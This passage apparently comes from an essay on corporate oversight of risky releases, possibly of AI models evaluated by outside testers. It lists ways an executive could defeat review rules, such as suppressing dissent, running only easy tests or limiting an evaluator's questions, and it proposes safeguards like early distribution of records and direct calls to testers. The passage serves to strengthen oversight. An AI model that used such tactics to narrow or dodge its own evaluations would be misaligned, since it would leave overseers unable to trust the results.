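A determined executive could get around most of these rules while appearing to follow them. She could privately promise customers a date and call the official one provisional. She could choose an agreeable author for the technical team's statement, or make dissent so unwelcome that the minutes never contain any. She could have someone understate the probability of a flaw, which is hard to expose when disasters are rare. She could have staff run only easy tests, limit an evaluator to harmless questions, or let the evaluator's contract expire.

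The rules are harder to defeat when a record leaves her control early. If the board's secretary already has the list of tests, removing one leaves a gap that someone else can see. If the tester's page goes to her and the directors at the same time, she can dispute it but can't rewrite it. An evaluator with a right like Apollo's can tell readers which questions it couldn't investigate. A ten-minute call to the tester before the vote would also tell directors whether the page they have is the one he wrote.
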